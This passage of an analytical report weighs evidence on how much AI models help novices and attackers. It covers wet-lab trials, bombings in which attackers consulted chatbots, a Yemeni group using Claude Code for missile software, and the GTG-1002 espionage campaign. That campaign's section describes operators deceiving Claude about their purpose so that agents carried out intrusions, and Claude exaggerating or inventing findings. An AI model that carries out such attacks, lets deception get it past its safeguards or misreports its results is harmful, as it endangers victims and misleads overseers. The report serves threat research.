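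The one set with no gain may be the most informative about the retrieval view. On this set, a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53% and novices without them 58%, which is not a significant difference. The researchers had given both groups the key published paper, and they suggest that the task therefore tested reading rather than literature search. If so, the models helped novices find the procedure but gave no measurable help once they had it. This evidence is thin, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer.

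Elsewhere, though, models may have helped with more than retrieval. Participants most often named explanations and information retrieval as the most useful help, and only 12% chose error detection. But in an automated analysis of their answers, models increased how often participants corrected major errors by 37 percentage points, with a wide interval of 6 to 67, and had no clear effect on independent research. Correcting an answer by known means is adaptation, and this may have helped the novices most, even though few of them said so.

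### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with o1 completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

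With such small groups, the model group would have a lead at least that large by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial partly measured the effect of their help. After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper's figures for the other group conflict, because it reports one success and then one more, but gives a total of three.

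The pilot is more useful for what the observers saw. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video, but its instructions kept mentioning a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. These were failures to fit general knowledge to the particular room and machines. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that later trials use mislabelled samples or missing materials to create hard-to-diagnose problems. Such a trial would test the planning view much more directly than either of these laboratory trials did.

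### Hands, questions and wrong advice

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory, and some of the participants' reports support it. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if watching someone do a job teaches it better than reading about it. Between the second week and the last, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs did.

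The pattern of successes fits this explanation less well. More than half of the internet group taught themselves cell culture within eight weeks, although it was supposed to be the difficult task because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The models also helped most clearly with this task. Molecular cloning, the only task on which the model group did worse, involves much work that a person can do at a desk.

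*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to recognise common failures, which have documented remedies, takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. The last two skills correspond closely to adaptation and novel planning, so if the estimates are right, the important question for any given attack is which of them it requires. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills. The trial supports them on cell culture, but the 6% completion rate for the core tasks suggests that a project can still be hard when one person needs several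 learnable skills at once.

Novices may also have used the models badly. The computer study suggests this, since people with models often scored lower than the models did alone. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, which is evidence against the idea that people just needed to ask more. As in the 2023 hackathon, the difficulty may have been in asking the right questions and spotting wrong answers, which a count of words exchanged would not measure.

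In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found a more mundane problem. They concentrate on a part of molecular cloning that needs no manual skill, working out which of the supplied pieces of DNA belong together and how to join them. The original analysis credited 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials with choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

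Many of the 56, however, had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. In their last attempt, 31 of the 60 used a wrong combination or a wrong method. Of the 29 who had both right, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% instead of 21%. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the others, so 41% could be too high for an average novice. Even so, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and manual skill could not have made an attempt with the wrong pieces succeed.

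The results resemble what the planning view predicts, with large gains in written answers, smaller ones in the early laboratory steps and none in completion, but the causes that researchers have identified are not failures of planning. Poor technique is a lack of tacit knowledge. Choosing the wrong pieces is a failure to adapt a standard method to the materials at hand. That choice was a short problem with a fixed answer, and a model that was better at long plans would not necessarily have got it right.

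Planning may still have mattered. Participants had to organise several tasks over eight weeks and recover from failed attempts, and the people who finished may have been better at this. The trial did not measure that ability separately. It does show that the work did not require a new method, since nine novices completed it with established ones, five of them without a model. This supports the weaker claim of the retrieval view. The trial provides little evidence on the stronger claim, that retrieval and adaptation account for most uplift, because it found so little uplift.

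### Newer models

An obvious objection to the trial is that its models are now old. Participants started in June 2025 with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, counted four new frontier models released during the trial. Writing for the evaluation organisation METR, he proposed repeating such trials about every six months. He said the $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle than finding people who could run one. As of December 2026, no newer laboratory trial with novices seems to have been made public.

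The indirect evidence suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. Both improvements should help novices in particular. But better advice would not remove every obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people who had the right pieces and the right method in 2025 still failed.

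Other evidence from 2026 suggests that laboratory work remains harder for AI than work on a screen. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. These scientists are trained, so inexperience cannot fully explain why AI helps less there.

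*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides better support for the planning view. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, took 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though tests with one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This resembles Kambhampati's distinction between knowing the pieces of a plan and being able to assemble them.

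It is less clear how much this matters for misuse. The benchmark scores an agent against what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible choice. The tasks also come from research, where nobody yet knows the answer. A novice who repeats an established procedure faces fewer open decisions and can look up fixes for many of the failures.

Righetti points out that while models scored below experts on benchmarks, companies could use the scores to help rule out danger. Models now outscore experts on most of the tests, so the scores no longer help rule out danger, but the trial shows that they do not establish a large practical effect either. Part of the problem is that written questions are tidier than the actual work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes this point about benchmarks built from charts and images chosen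 for scientific papers, which can miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary lab work. OpenAI's own benchmark, published in November 2026, uses 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. It should better show whether a model can interpret messy results, but it does not test whether a novice can produce results in the lab.

Even a clear gain in a new trial would imply a proportionally smaller increase in danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory success. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such an uplift would be far larger than anything the 2025 trial suggests, and the forecasters still expected other barriers to block much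 of its effect.

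## Published recipes in chemical and explosive attacks

Attackers have used published methods for explosives and chemical weapons many times, and a few have recently consulted a chatbot as well. Unlike the volunteers in laboratory trials, these attackers intended harm and had to handle every step, including delivery. But real attacks have no control group, so investigators seldom know what an attacker would have managed without the chatbot.

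### Aum Shinrikyo before AI

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful baseline because it already had most of what people fear a language model might supply. It had trained chemists, plenty of money and several years, and it chose sarin, a nerve agent known to chemists for decades. Its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

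Aum Shinrikyo had built a plant to make sarin in bulk, but it never produced what the cult's leaders had planned. Members made the Tokyo batch in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and they released it crudely. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the cult's weapons work as a complex engineering project. That seems a better description than following a recipe, since a chemist who can make a little of a dangerous substance still has to work out how to make a lot of it, survive the work and get it to the target.

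The cult's biological programme was much less successful. It sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks in 1990 and released anthrax over a neighbourhood in 1993 without injuring anyone, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the best-known study of both programmes, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which drew on long interviews with cult members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011, from CNAS, the think tank that published the study). If he was right, tacit knowledge is a lower barrier in chemistry than in biology, at least for trained people, but a novice with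 a chatbot lacks that training.

Aum had its procedure and still fell short, so a model that only retrieved procedures would probably have added little to its chemical programme. This fits the planning view but doesn't prove it. The cult rushed the Tokyo attack in response to the police. Some of its production problems may have had standard remedies that an experienced industrial chemist could have named, and a model that supplied them would have been adapting the procedure. Nobody knows how many of the problems had such remedies.

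*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Tokyo attack, several senior American public figures predicted that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. That did not happen, although knowledge of the chemistry remained available throughout. As with biological attacks, though, the reason may be that few groups wanted to try.

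The Oklahoma City bombing, a month after the Tokyo attack, killed 168 people, about thirteen times as many, though the bombers had nothing like Aum's money or staff. Brent and McKelvey question the tacit-knowledge barrier by citing another bomber, a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive well before language models existed. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes get through a difficult procedure, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Making an explosive is also very different from growing a virus.

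### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reported that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was virtually undamaged. Police said the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. The local sheriff called this a "game-changer" and said it was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device.

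The questions that police made public show only that the soldier used ChatGPT while preparing the attack. Some had nothing to do with building the bomb, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but if that is accurate, a search engine could have found the same information, perhaps more slowly.

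Nobody has shown that any answer changed the device or made it more harmful. Investigators were not sure what had set it off, but thought it might have been the flash from the soldier's gun. His notes described the explosion as a stunt meant to be a "wake up call", so he may not have seen the small amount of damage as a failure.

The bombing in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was much more powerful. A man drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic and detonated it, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI said it was probably the largest bombing scene it had dealt with in Southern California. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application indicate that the bomber had researched how to make powerful explosions in late January, nearly four months before the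 attack. However, no published evidence connects a particular answer from the application to the bomb.

The bomber also had other sources of help. Law enforcement sources described him as skilled at assembling explosive devices and a longtime rocket builder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). His alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, reportedly had a recipe similar to the Oklahoma City bombers'. Prosecutors alleged that Park shipped the bomber the main ingredient and stayed with him for two weeks, during which they ran experiments in a garage. The public evidence doesn't show whether a chatbot contributed to the experiments or duplicated what the men already knew. A trial might have settled some of this, but Park died in custody in June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*.

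ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, in *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Counting such cases shows how often attackers use chatbots, not how much the chatbots help. As more people use AI, more attackers will too, even if it gives them no advantage.

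Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University gathered more direct testimony about results in 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said AI had helped them make more powerful bombs, troubleshoot weapons and work out what had gone wrong in attacks. Most of this is adaptation as defined here, because the group was already making bombs and fighting with the same basic methods. But these are recollections, and Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

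### A guided rocket in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used the company's Claude models to write software for guided weapons. The group was trying to develop a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

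Claude Code, a version of the model that writes and edits software, did work that would otherwise have required engineers. It adapted an open-source autopilot to the group's flight computer, wrote control software and ran simulations. The users divided the work among several copies of the model, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through.

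The group fired a guided rocket in a test that appears to have failed. Within hours, the users returned to Claude for help finding out why.

This was a long engineering project that no ready-made procedure fully covered, so the case partly supports the planning view. However, people chose the goals, split up the work and decided when to test, and Anthropic says that the actors in its weapons-development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. The model helped most clearly by adapting existing software to a particular machine. This help was much more substantial than looking up a recipe and might have saved a small group months of work, though Anthropic gives no figure for the time saved.

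The failed launch is weak evidence that the model was inadequate. Experienced rocket engineers also have failed tests, and the public account doesn't include the cause, which could have been the software, the hardware or the people who assembled them. Whether Claude found the fault is also unknown. The group had an offline simulation toolkit by the time Anthropic banned its accounts, so it could continue some of the work without Claude.

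### Harm and the step that failed

| Case | Known method | Reported harm | What fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo, 1995 | Nerve agent | 13 dead, more than 5,500 injured | Bulk production and delivery |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Fireworks in a vehicle | Attacker dead, seven minor injuries | Little damage; cause of detonation uncertain |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Car bomb | Attacker dead, four injured | No known failure in making the bomb |
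| Yemen cell, reported 2026 | Open-source flight software | None reported | Flight test |

Harm in these cases doesn't increase with the difficulty of the method. The Palm Springs bomb worked, and the clinic's location, the time of day and luck may have affected the number of deaths more than anything a chatbot could have added. The Oklahoma City bombing shows how much harm a similar kind of attack can do. The retrieval view's weaker claim, that a known method is enough for serious harm with or without AI, is therefore correct for bombs. Las Vegas and Palm Springs give little support to its stronger claim, about where most uplift comes from, because neither case establishes that there was any uplift.

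The attackers in Tokyo and Yemen already had a method when they ran into trouble producing a weapon or making it fly. The Yemen cell could take its failed test back to the model, and Boko Haram's fighters could review one attack before the next, but a suicide bomber gets one attempt and cannot learn from a failure. A model that is good at diagnosing failures should therefore help an organised group more than a lone attacker, even if both have the same recipe.

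### Measurements of uplift in chemistry

Developers' safety thresholds usually cover chemical weapons alongside biological ones, but researchers have published much less about chemical uplift. Most public tests only check whether a model will answer. US government investigators posing as ordinary users got four popular chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). The German broadcaster DW reported that Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses and judged 32% of the results usable. These results are evidence about safeguards, but without a search-engine baseline they don't measure uplift.

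The main exception is the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, whose chemical part involved 137 people. All had taken at least one college-level chemistry course or the equivalent, but none had finished a chemistry degree. Forty-five planned an attack with the model from the start, while 92 planned with only a search engine. The next day, 45 of those 92 revised their plans with the model. The study counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revised ones.

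Chemistry did not pass, and the model gave no detectable help with the science. It came closer on operational matters such as avoiding detection, but only when people were revising a plan they already had. Because the rule required a gain in both comparisons, a model that only helped improve existing plans would fail it, even though real attackers may well start with a plan.

Specialists nevertheless rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, compared with 19% in biology. The figure was 68% for radiological weapons, the only domain with a confirmed gain.

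Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the study doesn't show whether someone following them would overcome the production and delivery problems that limited Aum. No chemical counterpart to the Active Site trial seems to be public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives some of the reasons. Laboratory tasks may injure participants, and researchers testing whether novices could make something dangerous may have to ask them to make a safer substitute. In chemistry, a safe substitute could also make the task too easy, because part of the difficulty of making a nerve agent is that it can kill the person making it.

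## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

An intrusion run through a company's AI model leaves a fuller record than a bombing, because the company can see both the attacker's requests and what the model did next. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group of spies had used Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies, with AI agents doing most of the hands-on work. Its account describes in unusual detail who made which decisions, although outsiders can check very little of it.

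Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who abuse AI. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. A Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the AI Incident Database puts the number at four at most.

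Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress about the case that December. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic spent the next ten days banning accounts and warning the affected organisations.

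### From a target to stolen data

The human operators chose a target for each operation and entered it into a framework, or scaffolding, that they had built beforehand. The framework connected Claude to hacking tools, moved the operation from one phase to the next, collected results from many sessions, and adjusted later requests to fit what the agents had discovered. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and the agents doing individual tasks did not see the wider plan.

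The agents first surveyed several targets at a time, looking for possible weaknesses. In one of the successful intrusions, they mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the most valuable systems. An agent would then find a weakness, research how to exploit it, and write and test the code to do so. In an example Anthropic gives, this work and the first steps inside the network took the agents one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

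Once inside, the agents collected login details, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one unlocked. People reviewed the stolen login details and decided whether to use them on particularly sensitive systems. The agents then searched databases and sorted the contents by their likely value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's example of this phase, two to six hours of agent work needed five to twenty minutes of human attention, mostly to approve what the group would take. The agents kept written records throughout, so another operator could pick up an interrupted operation. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

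If the shorter times in these ranges go together, and the longer times do too, the operator supplied roughly 3 to 5% of the working time in both examples. Anthropic estimates that people contributed more across the whole campaign, 10 to 20% of the effort, and that the agents carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. Graham also compared the agents' contribution to that of a ten-person team under one human manager.

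None of these figures seems to include the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said this was the hardest part of the system and needed intensive human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The word "tactical" therefore matters, but Anthropic dropped it in a shorter public summary and wrote that AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign", which readers could easily take to include the preparation.

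### Familiar tools and methods

The case supports the retrieval view. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security professionals use to test networks, and the code it wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic based its conclusion about the "orchestration of commodity resources" on this evidence. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. At the same hearing, Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, said that in many ways the attackers had just used commodity tools, and that defenders could use the same kind of automation to find and repair weaknesses.

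Even the framework had a precedent. CyberScoop reported that earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar one that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. It is unclear whether GTG-1002 knew of that work, but it shows that researchers not working for a state could also come up with the general design.

MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK. Its entry for the campaign lists each technique under a heading in the catalogue. This isn't independent confirmation that nothing was new, because MITRE took the details from Anthropic's own report. The headings are also broad enough to include new methods. For example, the heading for developing exploits would cover a new exploit as well as a copied one.

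The catalogue is no better at revealing planning. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the catalogue has no heading for an agent that links the stages of an attack or changes course partway through. Two attacks could have identical lists of techniques even if a person made every decision in one and an agent made most of them in the other.

The evidence for the retrieval view's stronger claim is limited because nobody has measured the uplift. The clearest apparent gain was in labour, since one operator could attack many organisations at once. Murray and colleagues would call this volume uplift. A state intelligence service could presumably have found ten skilled people instead, so Claude may have saved it effort without giving it an ability it lacked.

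There is no evidence that Claude made any single attack more likely to succeed. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, and suggested this could reflect either good defences or the limits of the AI-driven approach. Nobody can tell which without knowing how often the same group succeeds against similar targets without AI.

### Decisions that depended on earlier results

Inside an unfamiliar network, the agents had to use each discovery to decide what to try next. They wrote exploit code for the weaknesses they found and continued some operations over several days. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI systems autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. If many of those steps depended on earlier results, the agents were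 doing some of the adaptive work that matters most on the planning view.

Most of the campaign was adaptation by the definitions used here, because every step in the public account could be done with methods available elsewhere. The case therefore supports the retrieval view on novelty and gives some support to the planning view on length.

How much support the campaign provides depends on how many real decisions those hours of work contained, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. An ordinary script could try every stolen password on every system, which takes thousands of actions but hardly any planning. Making sense of an unfamiliar network and judging which data were worth stealing would be much harder to script. Soon after the report came out, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said it was still unclear which tasks AI had truly accelerated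 and which standard tools could have done, according to CyberScoop.

The human checkpoints are also hard to interpret. Anthropic estimates that each operation had perhaps four to six critical decision points. If the planning view is right, intrusions by AI agents will continue only when a human steps in. The checkpoints seem to fit that prediction, but giving an agent permission is different from rescuing one that is stuck. Klein said that Claude did not move from surveying a target to testing its defences until a person had reviewed the results. The group may have wanted that pause even if the agents could have continued, since a careless move could expose a spying operation.

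Some of the interventions sound like corrections. In the Wall Street Journal excerpt in the AI Incident Database, Klein says that operators sometimes told Claude to continue or stop, and sometimes told it that a result didn't look right. A count of each kind of intervention would be much better evidence about the agents' planning than the overall figure of 80 to 90%.

It would also help to know where the failed attacks stopped. If many got into a network and then stalled, that would suggest the agents had trouble adapting to unfamiliar surroundings. If most never found a way in, the victims' defences might be a better explanation. Anthropic's account doesn't include this information.

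### Invented results

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Such errors do more damage in a long operation because later steps rely on earlier reports. Suppose, for illustration, that an operation has ten steps and each report independently has a 95% chance of being accurate. The chance that all ten are accurate is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A person who catches a false report at a checkpoint can keep it from spoiling later steps, so even a few minutes of review may help a great deal.

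Software can catch some of these mistakes without human help, because a false password fails as soon as it is tried. But recognising that a supposed secret is already public requires knowing something about the subject or looking it up. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that operators had to spend more time carefully validating everything the model claimed. That is hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes, unless software did much of the checking or the operators did more of it at other times.

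A 2025 model made these mistakes, and newer models may make fewer of them. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Security companies usually publish "indicators of compromise" with a report like this, technical traces such as internet addresses and digital fingerprints of files that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Anthropic published none and didn't name the hacking tools. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont said on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing defences could already detect the techniques it described.

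The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar complaints. It also contrasted Anthropic's report with one the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which did include indicators for a group believed to be linked to China and to be using AI. According to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database, the technology news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

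Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham later repeated this under oath. This partly answers the complaint, because some defenders could use the indicators, but it doesn't help the public verify the story.

Critics also questioned the attribution to China. The original report gave almost no reasons for it, and no government agency had publicly confirmed it when SC Media examined the case. Graham later told Congress that the evidence included the infrastructure the group used to hide its activity, its targets and its working hours, which followed the Chinese workday and public holidays. The working hours suggest where the operators were, but they can't show who employed them.

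Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use private ones. She suggested they may have wanted Anthropic to notice them. Graham thought they used an American model because American models were the best available.

The day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected a large error in it. The summary had said the AI made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second. The lower rate is still faster than a human hacker could work, but the mistake didn't help Anthropic convince people who already thought it was exaggerating.

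Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models and their rivals, as did Meta, which had released open models. Readers can't judge from either company's motives whether Anthropic's account of the campaign is accurate.

The missing indicators matter more for defence than for the argument about planning. They could help confirm that the attacks took place and which tools the group used, but they would hardly show who decided what. The evidence for that is in the prompts, the code and the record of failures. Easterly asked for such material, and Anthropic has not published it with the case. Its figure of 80 to 90% is therefore an estimate that nobody outside the company has been able to check in public. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked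 spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the indicators Anthropic published in its September 2026 threat report concerned later operations.

Beaumont is probably right that the campaign's techniques were familiar, and that is a fair objection to any claim that they were new. It doesn't show that the campaign was harmless.

### Who did the planning

If Anthropic's figures are right, the agents executed most of the campaign. Just Security described it as "planned and executed primarily by an AI system rather than human operators", but planning an attack involves several kinds of decision, and different parts of the system handled them.

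| Part of the plan | Who or what handled it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the targets | People |
| Moving from one phase to the next | The framework, after human approval at key points |
| Keeping track of progress | The framework, with notes written by the agents |
| Dividing the attack into tasks | Unclear |
| Choosing the next action within a phase | Mostly the agents |
| Approving exploitation, the use of credentials and data theft | People |
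| Checking results | The agents, then people |

The entry marked "unclear" matters because breaking a distant goal into manageable tasks is a large part of planning. Anthropic's full report describes Claude dividing attacks into tasks for other copies of Claude, while its public summary and Graham's testimony say the attackers divided them. These accounts could both be true if people designed the general types of task and Claude filled them in for each target. In that case, Claude would have done less of the high-level planning than the full report seems to imply.

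The agents doing individual tasks for GTG-1002 never had to produce a whole plan, which planning benchmarks usually require. The framework kept a record of what had happened and moved the operation forward, while people caught some of the errors. A model that scores poorly on a planning benchmark could still be useful to an attacker with such a framework, and might be much more useful than a high-scoring model would be to an attacker who had to direct every step by hand.

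The framework also reduced the need for human planning. Once the group had built it, an operator could enter a new target and click a button, without repeating the hardest human work for each of the 30 organisations. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 their highest possible risk score even though it used an unremarkable number of techniques, and they attributed the score to how its scaffolding linked those techniques.

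Testers could find out how much the model contributes by running it with and without such a framework, then running weaker and stronger models in the same framework. They would also need to vary the amount of human help, and to record separately when a person approves the next step and when they correct a mistake.

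## The breach of 600 firewalls: scale without new methods

According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 had state backing and built its own framework. A few months later, a much less capable attacker used ordinary commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, with no known link to a state. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026 and reached more than 55 countries.

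### An easy way in

The firewalls were FortiGate devices, made by the American company Fortinet. Their owners had left the administrative login reachable from the internet and protected only by a weak password, with no second check such as a code from a phone. The attacker scanned the internet for such devices and tried commonly reused passwords, a method far older than language models. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

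A firewall's settings can include passwords and a map of the network behind it, so each breached firewall could help the attacker get into that network. In several organisations, the attacker took over the central system that manages user accounts and copied its whole database of login details. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often disable before using ransomware to lock a victim's files. AWS does not report that the attacker deployed ransomware.

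The attacker relied on models from at least two companies for almost everything, including writing tools, planning attacks and reporting results. AWS thought the number and variety of the tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. The code was clumsy and broke in unusual situations, but it worked on ordinary targets.

The attacker mostly failed at anything harder. Their own notes record targets that the owners had already patched and attacks that didn't suit the target's software version. The models gave them technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't debug a failed attempt or improvise when the standard approach didn't work. When a network was well defended, they gave up and looked for an easier one. AWS concluded that their advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

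These failures happened where attacks should stop if the planning view is right. The models had written the attacker full plans, with prioritised tasks, time estimates and expected success rates, but the attacker got stuck when conditions differed from the plan. However, the planning view also implies that uplift stays limited while such steps remain hard, and breaching more than 600 firewalls in under six weeks is a lot for someone of low-to-medium skill.

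It is unclear how much the models contributed to the failures. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach systems they had been unable to enter. AWS doesn't report the outcome. A more skilled person might have got better results from the same models, as the 2023 influenza hackathon suggested.

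AWS knew so much about the campaign because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. Investigators are more likely to find careless attackers than careful ones, so the known cases may make attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are.

AWS also judged that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is an informed opinion, but AWS had no comparison group, and a second campaign against the same kind of device casts some doubt on it. Greig (2026), in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*, reports that attackers had broken into more than 86,000 FortiGate firewalls and gateways in 194 countries, over 140 times as many devices as in the first campaign, also through reused or leaked passwords. The FortiBleed attackers used automated scripts, and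 if they wrote those without much help from AI, anyone who could program could already have reached this scale. AI's contribution to the 600 break-ins would then have been to provide the scripts to someone who couldn't have written them.

### Throughput as a form of uplift

Murray and colleagues' term "volume uplift" covers an increase in throughput, the number of attempts an attacker can make in a given time. Simple arithmetic shows how much such an increase can matter.

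If each attempt succeeds with probability p and an attacker makes N attempts, the expected number of successes is Np. If the attempts are also independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

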